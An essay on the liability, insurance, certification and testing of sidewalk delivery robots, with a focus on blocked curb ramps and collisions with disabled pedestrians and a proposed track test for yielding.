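A successful ADA case would mostly change how a city manages delivery robots. Someone who wants money for a broken wrist or a wrecked scooter usually has to rely on state injury law, which compensates physical harm much more readily than time spent stuck behind a robot.

### Injury, damage and a blocked path

A robot can injure a person, damage property, or block a path and make someone lose time, take a detour or wait in danger. Courts have long handled claims for injury and property damage. A blocked path rarely leads to a claim, although obstruction was the most common complaint on the Chicago petition's form.

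Whether a blockage leads to a claim can depend on luck. When a robot blocked Emily Ackerman's way out of a Pittsburgh street, she forced her wheelchair up the curb, and she would have had little to sue for. If the chair had tipped over and she had broken her wrist, she could have brought an ordinary injury claim, even though the robot never touched her.

Damage to a wheelchair or scooter counts as property damage, but the repair bill can understate the loss. A driver can rent a car during repairs, while someone with a custom-fitted power chair may have no substitute and could be stuck at home until it is fixed.

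### What an injured person has to prove

To win a negligence claim, a person must show that someone owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused them actual harm. A robot cannot be careless in the legal sense, so a court would look at the decisions of the people who built and ran it, such as how they mapped the route, tested the software and supervised the trip. A lawyer interviewed for AZ Big Media's *Who's at fault if DoorDash red delivery robots crash?* listed the operating company, the manufacturer, the remote operator and the programmer as possible defendants. Several of the main operators also develop their own robots, so an injured person may often deal with only one company.

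The best guide to a company's duty is a scooter case, the California Court of Appeal's *Hacala v. Bird Rides, Inc.* (2023). Sara Hacala said she tripped on a crowded Los Angeles sidewalk over a Bird scooter's back wheel, which was sticking out from behind a trash can. The court held that a company that puts scooters on public streets must use ordinary care to find and move any that pose an unreasonable risk. It rejected Bird's argument that it had no duty to protect her from the customer who left the scooter there, noting that Bird could foresee such injuries and had promised in its city permit to take steps to prevent them.

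The ruling let Hacala's case against Bird continue without deciding whether the company had been careless. It should apply at least as strongly to robots, since a robot company has no customer to blame for where the robot stopped. It also shows that permit conditions can help an injured pedestrian, even though the company makes those promises to the city. But the judges dismissed Hacala's claims against Los Angeles, because California law protects a city from liability for failing to enforce its own rules.

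Carelessness could be hard to prove when the mistake is somewhere in a large software system. In *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, Casey (2020) argues that an injured person need not find the faulty line of code. Courts already let juries infer negligence from an accident that would not normally happen without it, and a robot's detailed logs can support that inference. This works only if the injured person can get the logs before the company deletes them.

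Under strict product liability, an injured person does not have to prove carelessness but must prove that the product was defective. In July, the Arizona Supreme Court (2026) ruled that they must also prove separately that the defect made the product unreasonably dangerous. The case involved a Toyota whose driver fell asleep and hit another car. The court held that the Toyota was not defective merely because it lacked a lane departure warning, since drivers remain responsible for staying awake. A robot company could similarly argue that a robot is not defective just because better sensors exist, but the comparison is weak because a pedestrian, unlike a driver, has no control over the machine and no duty to supervise it.

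Robot companies may have a defense against strict liability, which traditionally applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products. Many operators keep their robots and sell only deliveries, so a court could decide that they provide a service. The injured person would then have to prove negligence.

Under comparative fault, a court reduces an award by the injured person's share of the blame. In New Jersey and Texas, someone who bears more than half the blame recovers nothing. Burke Robertson (2024) expects that when a driver trusts a partly automated car too much, the automaker will bear the main liability, perhaps with a reduction for the driver's own fault. A delivery robot has no driver to share the blame. If the person supervising it works for the operator, the operator is normally also responsible for that person's mistakes.

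Comparative fault could still hurt disabled plaintiffs, because a company might argue that a blind person should have noticed the robot. Courts are supposed to compare a blind person's conduct with that of a reasonably careful blind person, but sighted jurors may find that hard to judge.

### The lawsuits so far

Trudy Perez's suit against Starship will test several of these rules. On September 22, 2023, when Perez was 73, one of the company's robots crossed in front of her at Arizona State University. Her complaint alleges that it reversed without warning as she walked behind it, hit her lower leg and knocked her down. According to the police report, as described in Liz Carey's *Can You Believe It?* (2026), the robot then reversed again and hit her while she was on the ground. The officer recorded a cut on her arm. Doctors later diagnosed a spinal fracture, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman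 sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026).

Perez has sued Starship for negligence and product liability, and she has also sued an unnamed remote operator, FOX 10 Phoenix reports. She says the operator either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her. She also alleges that Starship was using the campus as a testing ground and that the robot broke the law by failing to yield. That law, *Arizona Statutes § 28-1224* (Counsel Stack), also prohibits robots from unreasonably interfering with pedestrians. She wants compensation for medical costs, lost wages, and pain and suffering.

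Starship blames Perez's own negligence, injuries she already had, and a third party. Arizona generally makes each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault, so blaming somebody else could save Starship money even if that person never appears in court. If a jury valued Perez's losses at $200,000 and assigned 25 percent of the fault to her and 15 percent to a third party, Starship would owe the remaining 60 percent, or $120,000.

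A company can argue that an injury existed before the incident, and many disabled people have extensive medical records that it can cite as evidence. A company must generally pay for making an existing condition worse, but both sides may need expensive medical experts to separate the new harm from the old.

Starship gave the robot's video to the police, an advantage for Perez that many injured pedestrians lack. A Starship employee also asked for her contact details so he could send her insurance information and "promo codes," according to 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered 'Promo Codes' to Apologize*. The case appears to be unresolved.

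Conor Shannon, the cyclist injured in Jersey City in October 2025, has hired a lawyer to sue Uber and Avride. Miami Herald's *Bicyclist to Sue After Crash With Robot That Allegedly Tried to Flee* (2026) reported that the lawyer had not yet filed the suit, although the headline of News 12 New Jersey's *New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot 'hit-and-run'* (2026), published four days earlier, in May, suggested that Shannon had already sued. In mid-July, Cortright still described the suit as a plan. It is unclear whether Shannon has filed since.

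Shannon has a witness, Sarah Ahern, who told News 12 that the robot pulled into the street directly in front of him. She then blocked it with her leg and photographed it. Uber could argue that Avride controlled the robot, so Shannon's lawyer would need to show that Uber was itself careless or had enough control to share responsibility. Avride has declined to discuss the crash because of the legal dispute. Shannon's lawyer would probably want a jury to see Avride's claim on its website that collisions with people were "out of the question."

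A cyclist in Austin, Texas, is seeking $250,000 from Avride. The amended complaint alleges that a robot "negligently crossed into the Plaintiff's path," according to Hoodline's *Austin cyclist sues Avride Inc over collision with autonomous robot* (2025). All three disputes involve a collision and a serious injury, perhaps because smaller losses are not worth a lawyer's time.

### Europe's new product liability rules

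A European plaintiff may soon have an easier case than Perez. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies sell or first put into service after December 9, 2026. The phrase "put into service" can cover a company that uses its own robots without selling them.

The directive treats software as a product and keeps manufacturers responsible for defects in updates they control. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect when an obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary use, which might well cover a robot that reversed into someone without warning.

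These rules could apply to new robots that Coco sends to Helsinki or Turku, but older robots remain under the previous law. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm and damage to private property, but not time lost while stuck behind a robot.

### Paying for broken property

Property claims are simpler because someone can get a repair estimate. Serve said it would pay for the damage after its robot broke a Chicago bus shelter in March 2026, according to the Miami Herald. It is unclear who paid for the shelter that Coco's robot broke two days later.

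A private owner may have more trouble than a city getting a robot company to pay for damage. The company may quickly promise to pay for a broken bus shelter that makes the news, but not for a scratched car or bent wheelchair. TechYes' *Starship delivery robot kentucky car accident*, a copy of a story from The Verge, mentions a Texas driver whose car had $2,600 of damage after a collision with a Starship robot. She was at first left to pay her insurance deductible, and Starship reportedly paid after a journalist contacted the company.

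### Insurance, indemnity and fees

A court award is of little use if the company cannot pay it, so governments require insurance. Cities often also require an indemnity, which is a company's promise to cover claims made against the city.

| Rules | Liability insurance | Indemnity for the city | Fees and other charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles (2021) | $1 million, plus a $1 million umbrella policy | Yes, including ADA claims | $10,000 a year for up to 50 robots, $20,000 for more; a $100 bond per robot; the city's costs |
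| Kirkland | An amount the city accepts | Yes, for injury and property damage | Yearly fee per robot; at least $1,500 each time city staff remove one |
| Arizona (state law) | $100,000 | None in the insurance section | None in the insurance section |

Arizona Legislature's *28-1228. Insurance* requires each company to have an insurance policy with at least $100,000 in coverage, not the $10,000 Carey gives. A lawyer interviewed by KYMA described the requirement as $100,000 for each robot, but the statute includes no separate amount per robot.

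Even $100,000 in coverage may pay only a small part of the costs of a spinal fracture. Legislators questioned the amount in 2020, when Tempe faced a $10 million suit over the woman killed by Uber's test car, according to AZ Bike Law's *Personal delivery device*. The bill passed the House 31 to 29 with the amount unchanged. A company owes any award above its coverage, but an injured person may have trouble collecting from a company with few assets.

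Los Angeles gives injured people much better protection, with up to $2 million of cover for a single accident. The bond it requires is far smaller, at $100 per robot, or $22,500 for a fleet of 225. The LADOT rules let the city use the bond for costs such as removing and storing badly parked robots, but they give a blocked pedestrian no right to any of it.

The Los Angeles indemnity covers alleged ADA violations caused by where a robot stops, even if the claim exceeds the company's insurance. It applies unless the city's "sole willful misconduct" caused the loss. The company that controls the robot therefore pays if the city loses an ADA case, which weakens the city's financial reason to enforce its rules. The company may have to use its own money, because ordinary liability insurance usually covers injury and property damage, not discrimination.

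The City of Kirkland charges $1,500, or the actual cost if higher, when its staff have to remove a robot. This gives companies a strong reason to collect their own broken robots, but the charge does not apply to a working robot that blocks a ramp and then drives away.

West Hollywood's fees are meant for accessibility improvements, and Next City reports that Washington, D.C., is also working with companies to raise new revenue. A share of the robots' advertising revenue could also pay for repairs. Fixing a broken ramp would help far more people than compensating one person, but a city that depends on the income may become reluctant to reduce the robot fleet.

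### Forty seconds in the road

Suppose a wheelchair user is crossing a four-lane street while a working robot waits on the ramp at the far side. The light changes, and she spends 40 seconds in the road before the robot moves. Nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged.

| Where it happens | What she receives | What happens to the city | What the operator pays or risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Nothing | Can bill the operator for its costs | Those costs; a smaller fleet or loss of its permit |
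| Kirkland | Nothing | Collects no removal charge | Possibly a small ticket; loss of its permit |
| Arizona | Nothing | Pays nothing | Possibly a traffic ticket |
| West Hollywood | Nothing directly | May collect a contract penalty | The penalty, if the city finds an ADA violation |
| European Union | Nothing under the directive | Pays nothing under the directive | Nothing under the directive |

A delivery robot that fails to yield breaks a rule in at least Los Angeles, Kirkland and Arizona, but that does not automatically mean anyone owes compensation to the person the rule was meant to protect.

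Negligence law does not help her because she has no injury or damaged property. Strict liability does not help either, because she would still have to prove harm even though she would not have to prove carelessness. Many states allow people who were in immediate physical danger to sue for serious emotional distress. She might have a claim if she developed a lasting anxiety disorder, but probably not for 40 seconds of fear.

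California law offers two other possible claims. A person can sue over a public nuisance if it harmed them differently from the general public, and the California Court of Appeal let Hacala sue on that basis because of her physical injury. A wheelchair user could argue that being unable to step around a robot is also a different kind of harm, though that would extend the ruling. The state's Disabled Persons Act sets minimum damages of $1,000 for each violation, but a wheelchair user suing under it would first have to overcome the obstacles that defeated the scooter plaintiffs in San Diego.

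She could also sue the city under Title II. Courts generally award money only if a city was deliberately indifferent to disabled people's rights, and many no longer award it for emotional distress. In Los Angeles, the operator would have to pay the city's lawyers as well as any award, so it could spend thousands of dollars on a case in which she received nothing.

In practice, she bears the loss. At $20 an hour, the 40 seconds she lost are worth 22 cents. The danger is a larger loss. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so a one-in-a-million chance of being killed would amount to a loss of about $13. Nobody has measured the actual risk, which must depend heavily on the street.

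### Who can prevent a blocked ramp most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing losses on the "cheapest cost avoider," the party that can prevent them at the lowest cost. A party that has to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it whenever prevention costs less.

The wheelchair user is a poor candidate to bear the cost. She could check the far ramp before crossing, but a robot might arrive after she starts. She could take another route, but she would have to do so on every trip, including the many when no robot would have been there. The city could build wider ramps, usually for thousands of dollars each.

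The operator can often solve the problem by changing a map. If a worker took five minutes to mark each of 1,000 ramps as a place not to wait, the job would take about 83 hours and cost about $3,300 at $40 an hour. If the change prevented ten blockages a day, each with an expected harm of $13, the harm avoided would exceed the cost in under four weeks.

Operators would face higher costs at corners where a robot has nowhere else to wait, because they might have to take a longer route or give up some deliveries. The operator could still be the cheapest cost avoider, but the city might do better to rebuild a corner that was already causing trouble for everyone.

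### Making the operator pay

Legislators could fine the operator for each blockage, require it to pay a fixed sum to the person blocked, or hold it strictly liable for injuries. A fine gives the operator a reason to change its robots, and the city can impose one without a blocked wheelchair user having to hire a lawyer, but the city keeps the money. Fixed damages would compensate the wheelchair user even though her loss is hard to value, and would give her a reason to report the blockage.

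The right amount depends on what share of blockages lead to a payment. If the average blockage does $13 of harm and only one in 50 leads to a payment, each payment would need to be about $650 for the operator to bear the full cost. If robot logs recorded every blockage and the operator paid for each one, $13 would be enough.

Operators could reasonably object to a much larger sum. Suppose 100 robots each blocked one person a week, or 5,200 people a year in total. At $13 each, the harm would be about $68,000. Damages of $1,000 per person would cost the operator $5.2 million if everyone claimed, but $104,000 if one person in 50 did. Damages of that size could roughly match the harm or ruin the operator, depending on how many people claim.

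High charges could also make robots unprofitable and send some deliveries back to cars, which are more dangerous. According to the Miami Herald, Serve told CBS News that its robots had made hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 "without a single serious incident." That is a good reason not to punish every small mistake heavily, but it is weak evidence about blockages that the company would not count as serious.

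A moderate fine is unlikely to drive robots off the street. Each robot at Ohio State averages about 12 deliveries a day. At that rate, one $650 fine per robot a year would add about 15 cents to the cost of each delivery. California already fines drivers at least $250 for parking at a wheelchair ramp, so fining a robot company the same amount would not favor cars.

False claims are another worry, particularly with fixed damages. Video could settle most disputes, but the operator holds it. A city could require the operator to save the footage whenever someone complains, and treat the complaint as true if the footage disappears.

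Strict liability makes more sense for injuries. Under negligence law, an operator that takes reasonable care pays nothing for accidents that still happen, so it has little reason to consider whether it is sending too many robots down a crowded street. In 1980, the economist Steven Shavell showed that strict liability corrects this by making a business pay for the harm from every additional trip. Courts could still reduce an award when someone carelessly ran into a robot.

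A city could start with a $250 fine for each confirmed ramp blockage and give half of it to the person who was stuck. It could adjust the amount after a year, once it knew how many blockages people report.

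## What tests would catch a robot that fails to yield

Testing robots with volunteers before launch could reveal a failure to yield before it affects the public, whereas a fine comes only after a robot has blocked someone. Using volunteers would also address part of the AODA Alliance's objection to experiments on people who haven't consented. In most of the United States, though, an operator can deploy a robot on sidewalks without showing anyone outside the company that it yields.

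### What governments check before launch

In Washington State, operators certify their own robots on a state form. The City of Kirkland asks for a copy of that form, proof of insurance and cybersecurity protections, and a sworn affidavit about privacy. Its ordinance also requires robots to detect a person 25 feet away, but none of these documents has to include a test result. The city would find out whether the robots can do this during the six-month pilot, while they are operating around residents.

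This order of events seems to be common. Han and colleagues interviewed eight robotics practitioners, four from companies and four from universities, who described companies that dealt with accessibility only after problems arose.

Japan checks more in advance. According to METI, the industry ministry, a revised Road Traffic Act opened public roads on April 1, 2023, to robots that meet size and structure requirements. The law calls them remotely operated small vehicles, limits them to 6 kilometers per hour (3.7 miles per hour) and requires them to give way to pedestrians. DIGITIMES reports that operators need safety certification from the Robot Delivery Association, an industry body, before they apply to the regional government. Unlike size and structure, giving way can't be checked on a parked robot. It is unclear whether the association tests robots around wheelchairs or canes. Such tests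 will matter more if Japan allows more capable machines, for which a METI working group has drawn up a roadmap.

South Korea has the closest thing to a driving test for sidewalk robots. Since November 2023, a robot has needed a safety certificate to use sidewalks there, and a certified robot has the legal status of a pedestrian. The robot must pass all 16 test items, which include speed control, emergency stops, obstacle detection, crossing at crosswalks, keeping to its operating zone and control devices, according to Asia Business Daily's *Newbility Expands Nationwide with Safety-Certified Autonomous Robots*. GCA Korea, a certification consultancy, also lists dynamic stability and remote operation. None of these eight items mentions a wheelchair, a cane or a guide dog. The other eight might, and they could be checked in the ministry notice that sets the criteria, which TÜV Rheinland's *Procedures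 and Standards for Outdoor Mobile Robot Operation Safety Certification* identifies as No. 2025-021.

The size limits are loose. GCA Korea lists a maximum weight of 500 kilograms (1,100 pounds), a maximum width of 80 centimeters (31.5 inches), and a top speed of 5 to 15 kilometers per hour, depending on weight. A robot of the maximum width would leave 28.5 inches of a 60-inch passing space, too little for a 30-inch-wide wheelchair.

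The most useful feature of the Korean scheme is that a robot can pass with restrictions. Hyundai's MobED Pro received its certificate in June 2026, but it may not use crosswalks because the company applied without taking the crosswalk test. Its remote control also works only within the operator's line of sight (Shin, 2026, *HyundaiMotor's Robot Hits the Streets*). Baemin's new delivery robot passed the crosswalk test a month later. An American city could similarly bar robots from 48-inch-wide paths unless they had passed a test at that width.

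A certificate also gives inspectors a fixed description of the robot. *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot* (Ko, 2026) gives the new Baemin robot a top speed of 15 kilometers per hour, but *배민, 새 로봇 인증 취득해 다음달 출격…자율주행 배달 성능도 UP* (현, 2026) reports that the certificate registers it at 9. Its registered weight is 99.8 kilograms, just under the 100 kilograms above which Korean rules cap a robot's speed at 10 kilometers per hour. Companies evidently design robots to fit the test, and that is a good reason to include wheelchairs in it.

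The Korea Legislation Research Institute's English contents list shows that Korean law has separate articles on revoking certificates and on compulsory insurance. The rules may soon become more complicated. *로봇·피지컬 AI 입법 속도 내는데…안전·책임 기준 '제각각'* (이, November 2026) reported that parliament was moving quickly on new robot bills, but that ministries were taking different approaches. It also described a need for social norms on how people and robots share space, which the certificate does not appear to cover.

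### Standards that are missing or unfinished

A city without its own engineers would normally borrow a test from a standards body. The obvious candidate is ISO 4448, a planned series on robots in public areas from the International Organization for Standardization. ISO (2024) published the first part in August 2024 as a technical report, an informational document that sets no requirements. Work on the rest is well behind. Innovation Factory's *Urban Robotics Foundation*, a profile of a contributing group, gives 2025 as the target for completing the series.

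In May 2026, ISO listed Part 3, on how a robot anticipates risks along its route, as a newly registered project. Part 5, on robots' access to pedestrian paths, was only a proposal in May 2024. A few days earlier, ISO had abandoned the proposal for Part 8, on how robots communicate with people on footways. Another part may cover that subject, but a city writing permit rules now can't wait for it.

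ISO 13482, published in 2014, is a safety standard for personal care robots. *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* argues that it is unsuitable for public places because it has no requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders. The standard mainly covers the person the robot serves, much as Title III of the ADA mainly covers customers. UL 3300, an American standard for service, education and entertainment robots, deals with product hazards such as fire and electric shock, so a robot could meet it and still block curb ramps while waiting.

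Another standard, ISO 18646-2, includes tests of obstacle avoidance and of driving through a narrow passage, but ISO (2024) says it covers only indoor environments. Getting through a gap without touching the walls also doesn't show that a robot would yield the gap to someone else.

American robot standards are voluntary unless a law or regulation cites them, which federal, state and local authorities increasingly do, according to *出口商品技术指南*, an export guide from China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM). The guide's table of important US robot standards covers factory robots in detail but has no entry for sidewalk robots. A state legislature could make a yielding test compulsory by citing it in a single sentence of law, once someone has written the test.

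### A track test in seven parts

Existing documents offer a good format for these tests. According to ISO's summary, a technical report that accompanies ISO 13482 sets out each test as a principle, apparatus, procedure and pass or fail criteria. CEN-CENELEC's *CWA 17835:2022* (2022) provides a European template for testing a whole robot system and includes a worked example in which a mobile platform has to keep its distance.

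Farm robots provide a closer model because they work outdoors among people. *HRI Live Detection Test Procedure v1.2* (2025), from ARRNet, a British network on farm-robot regulation, describes a test with human participants on a straight path 10 to 20 meters long and 2 to 4 meters wide, with obstacles placed at random. A human observer marks each of the robot's responses as correct or incorrect. To protect participants, the robot must first pass an offline test of whether its software can detect people.

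A sidewalk version needs a narrower path, a mock curb ramp and people who use mobility aids. The table is based on assumed widths of 24 inches for the robot and 30 inches for the wheelchair.

| Test | Setup | Measurement | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on at 48 inches | Lane 40 feet long with a passing space at each end; the robot is 10 feet in when a wheelchair user enters the far end | Distance the user has to reverse; time until the lane is clear | No reversing; clear within 15 seconds |
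| Occupied ramp | Robot waits on the far ramp of a mock four-lane street while a wheelchair user crosses | Time the user spends stopped in the street; clear width beyond the ramp | Zero seconds; 48 inches |
| Overtaking | Robot comes up behind a slow wheelchair user on a 60-inch path; then a mobility scooter comes up behind the robot on an 8-foot path | Following distance; changes of side; sudden stops | Stays 6 feet back; changes side at most once; no sudden stop |
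| Sweeping cane | Blind walker follows a wall toward the robot, with the wall on the left, then on the right | Contact with the cane or person; whether the walker has to leave the wall | No contact; no detour |
| Guide dog | Handler and dog approach on an 8-foot path; in other runs they pass the robot, stop and turn back | Closest distance to the dog; time the pair have to wait | At least 2 feet; no more than 5 seconds |
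| Wheelchair pushed backward by foot | Rider crosses the robot's path with their back to the direction of travel | Direction the software predicts; closest distance | Correct direction by 10 feet; never closer than 3 feet |
| Lost connection | Testers cut the radio link while the robot is on a ramp | Time until the ramp is clear | 5 seconds |

The numbers are starting points, and a city would want to adjust them after trying the tests on real robots. Most of them follow from the widths and speeds given earlier. For example, the 15 seconds give a robot about seven seconds to back up 10 feet at 1 mile per hour, plus time to recognize the problem and pull into the passing space.

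To pass the head-on test on a 48-inch path, a robot has to back out. Han and colleagues showed their interviewees two other ways for a robot to deal with a pedestrian, going around at a safe distance or stopping to let the person by, but the path is too narrow for either. An operator that doesn't want to build a robot that reverses could accept a certificate for wider sidewalks only.

The ramp test measures the user's delay because a robot can hold someone up while appearing to behave correctly. It also checks the clear width beyond the ramp, because a robot that rolls forward onto a narrow sidewalk still blocks the way.

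The scooter runs recreate Mark Chaney's collision in West Hollywood. The cane test catches robots that always keep right. If the wall is on the robot's right, a blind person following that wall comes straight toward the robot, which has to move left to let them pass.

DREDF's example of a wheelchair pushed backward comes from tests by Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto. She describes the tests in *Sidewalk Toronto and Why Smarter is Not Better* (2018). Every self-driving model she tested would have run over her friend in the wheelchair. The developers said that the models were immature and would improve with more data about people in wheelchairs. When she tested them again, they gave the same result with greater confidence. Treviranus supposed that the extra examples had taught the models that wheelchairs travel in the direction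 their users face.

That guess is plausible. An update that improves a robot's average performance can make it worse for one unusual person, so testers should repeat the backward-wheelchair test whenever the operator retrains its models, even if the robot has already passed it.

The lost-connection test also needs a carefully chosen pass mark. The contents list of the report that accompanies ISO 13482 includes a procedure for safe operation when a wireless command device loses communication (ISO, 2020). A prompt stop is the natural pass mark for most machines, but a delivery robot that stops on a curb ramp can strand people, so it should have to leave the ramp by itself before stopping. Testers could also cut the motor power and time how long one person takes to drag the robot clear.

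Testers can begin with a mannequin in a wheelchair on a motorized base and a dummy dog in a harness. They should bring in volunteers only when the robot has stopped making dangerous mistakes. The final runs need people who use mobility aids in daily life, because an actor swinging a cane may not move as a blind person does. Disabled participants should be paid.

Whether a robot passes also depends on its remote operator. If the operator watches only the robot being tested, the result will be better than the service the public gets. Testers should have the operator supervise as many robots as on an ordinary shift, including one or two others that need help at the same moment.

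### Kirkland's five seconds as a measurement

Kirkland's rules are the closest thing to a yielding test in American law. A robot within 25 feet of a person must sound a signal, and it has five seconds to move to the right or leave a ramp. To measure compliance, testers need to define when the five seconds start and what counts as having moved to the right or left the ramp.

The ordinance applies when the robot "is within twenty-five feet of a person." The clock should therefore start when the person is actually within that distance, even if the robot has not detected them, because otherwise a robot with poor detection would get extra time. Testers could paint a line 25 feet away, film from above, and start the clock when the first part of the wheelchair, cane or dog crosses the line. If the person was already inside the line, the clock would start when the robot's first wheel touched the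 ramp.

A ramp is clear when the robot's last wheel is off it. A typical ramp up a 6-inch curb is about 6 feet long, so a 2-foot robot has to travel 8 feet to clear it from the bottom. At 3 miles per hour that takes 1.8 seconds, which leaves 3.2 seconds for the software to detect the person and choose a response. A working robot should manage this unless something is in its way. Testers should put a second pedestrian at the top of the ramp in some runs, since a robot that relies on an open exit will fail at real corners when someone is standing there.

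The rule about moving right should set a distance limit rather than a time limit, because a fast robot can reach a pedestrian before its five seconds are up. If the robot had to be fully to the right before it came within 10 feet of the pedestrian, it would have just over one second to move at 6 miles per hour and about two seconds if it slowed to 2 miles per hour. Operators would then have a reason to slow their robots down or have them detect pedestrians from farther away.

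Kirkland could extend these measurements from the track to its pilot. Operators already have to report miles per week in each pilot area. They could also report how often a robot was on a ramp with someone within 25 feet, and how often it left in time. One obstacle is the ordinance's privacy affidavit, which commits the operator not to gather or store data, such as photos and location data, beyond what navigation and delivery require. An operator could reasonably argue that it may not keep the records that would show whether it obeyed the five-second rule. The city could fix this by allowing operators to store those records securely for a short time for safety checks.

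### Datasets, benchmarks and simulators

Researchers have built parts of the offline test that should come before track testing. *Deep Detection of People and their Mobility Aids for a Hospital Robot* (Vasquez et al., 2017) provides more than 17,000 labeled images of people walking, using wheelchairs, being pushed in wheelchairs, and using crutches or walking frames. It doesn't include white canes or guide dogs, which the hospital setting helps explain. PMMA, the Montreal dataset described earlier, does include canes. A single average would hide the detectors' very low scores for people with canes, so a city should ask for separate results for each mobility aid.

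A score per image is still only a rough guide to what happens in an encounter. A robot may take dozens of images of one person as it approaches. If the software missed people in 10 percent of images at random, it would almost never miss the same person in every image. But if it fails to recognize one kind of wheelchair, it may get every image of that chair wrong. Testers should count how many people the software misses or mislabels throughout an approach.

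Social navigation benchmarks test how a robot moves among people. SocNavBench (Biswas et al., 2021) replays the recorded paths of real pedestrians while researchers' software steers a simulated robot among them. The pedestrians move realistically but can't react to the robot, so the benchmark is poorly suited to studying cooperation. It does reasonably approximate an encounter with a wheelchair user who has no room to move aside.

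*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis et al., 2023) lists eight principles for judging a robot, including safety, comfort and politeness. The usual scores include collisions, time to reach the goal, and how close the robot comes to people. A robot waiting on a ramp does well on collisions and loses only a few seconds of its own time, so a benchmark for sidewalks should also score the delay it causes other people.

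Simulators can generate far more situations than a test track. MetaUrban, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds streets with varied layouts, objects and moving pedestrians for software to practice in. URBAN-SIM, a 2025 successor, includes eight movement and navigation tasks and was tried with four kinds of robot, including wheeled and legged machines. Electric wheelchairs appear in this research mainly as machines for software to steer, but a yielding test needs to include them as pedestrians, with a user who has somewhere to go and may be tired, annoyed or late.

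UrbanVerse, also from 2025, builds 160 simulated scenes from videos of walks through real cities in 24 countries. A robot trained in these scenes completed a 300-meter outdoor route with two human interventions. That is encouraging for software that had not been trained on a real street, but it works out to nearly 11 interventions a mile, so success in a simulator does not yet guarantee a reliable robot outside.

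A simulator can include only what its programmers thought of and managed to model. Kumar, the Pennsylvania engineer who discussed the Chicago bus shelter crashes, called unanticipated situations "edge cases," and told GRASP Lab that there are "millions of things that can go wrong and will go wrong." A simulator whose glass panels reliably reflected laser pulses would have hidden the problem in Chicago. If simulated pedestrians always step around a stopped robot, the robot will never learn that stopping can trap someone. Recordings of blind people walking, like those Kim and colleagues made, could make simulated pedestrians move more realistically.

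### How many encounters are enough

Suppose a robot fails to yield with probability p each time it meets a wheelchair user, independent of other encounters. The chance that it completes n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95 percent confidence, that chance must be no more than 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for small p gives n ≈ 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n encounters with no failures, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

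The earlier figure of 3,000 encounters for a rate below one in 1,000 comes from this. If a robot passes 20 pedestrians a mile and one in 100 uses a wheelchair, it meets one wheelchair user every five miles and would have to travel 15,000 miles to meet 3,000.

| Wheelchair encounters with no failure | Failure rate ruled out | Miles of ordinary service |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 in 20 | 300 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,500 |
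| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 15,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 150,000 |

A large fleet can cover that distance quickly. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, reports that Baemin's more than 20 robots in Seoul travel over 7,000 kilometers (about 4,350 miles) a month. At that pace they would reach 15,000 miles in about three and a half months. To show that its bus shelter crash was the first of its kind, Coco told GRASP Lab that its robots had completed more than a million miles of deliveries. On the same assumptions, that distance would include 200,000 encounters with wheelchair users, but the mileage can't support any claim about yielding unless someone counted the times the robots failed to yield.

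The distance depends heavily on the assumptions about pedestrians. If one in 200 used a wheelchair, it would double to 30,000 miles. On a busy street with 100 pedestrians a mile, it would fall to 3,000. A city could replace these guesses with its own counts in a few days.

Encounters on the same route are also unlikely to be independent. If each wheelchair user meets the robots 20 times, and the results of one person's encounters have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the standard correction is 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1, or 2.9. 3,000 encounters would then provide about as much evidence as 1,030 independent ones, and the fleet would need to travel 43,500 miles to show the same thing.

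Curb ramps are harder to test because they are a small part of any trip. If one wheelchair encounter in 20 happens at a ramp, 15,000 miles would include only 150 ramp encounters. Even if the robot yielded in all of them, the test would rule out only failure rates above 2 percent at ramps. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 would take 300,000 miles. A robot could easily have a low overall failure rate and still have a serious problem at ramps, where failing to yield is most dangerous.

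Software updates also reduce the data available for each version. If Baemin released a major update every month, each version would have about 870 wheelchair encounters on these assumptions, enough to rule out a failure rate above roughly one in 290. Pooling data from several versions is reasonable when the changes are small, but risky after a company has replaced its whole navigation system, as Serve announced it would do in December 2026.

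A rule that allows no failures can also reject good robots. A robot that fails once in 10,000 encounters has about a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 3,000. The city can allow for this by deciding in advance to run a longer trial that permits one failure. With one failure in n encounters, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, so one failure in 4,700 encounters gives about the same limit as none in 3,000. The operator should not be able to extend the trial after seeing a failure, because it could then keep testing until the robot passed.

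### What each kind of test can show

Running 3,000 track tests would cost too much, but 60 runs of each of the seven tests would catch most robots with a serious fault. A robot that fails one run in 20 has less than a 5 percent chance of passing all 60 runs of a test. The full set is 420 runs, which would take about 21 hours at three minutes each. Since 60 identical runs are not much better than one, the runs need to vary in light, speed and type of wheelchair.

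A robot that passes may still fail one time in 20 or more often on the street, because the tests use a few chosen situations and an engineer can tune a robot to them. Testers can make this harder by keeping some details secret, such as where an obstacle will be or which way a person will turn. They also need a rule for repeat attempts, because even a robot that fails once in 1,000 runs has about a one in three chance of failing at least once in 420 runs.

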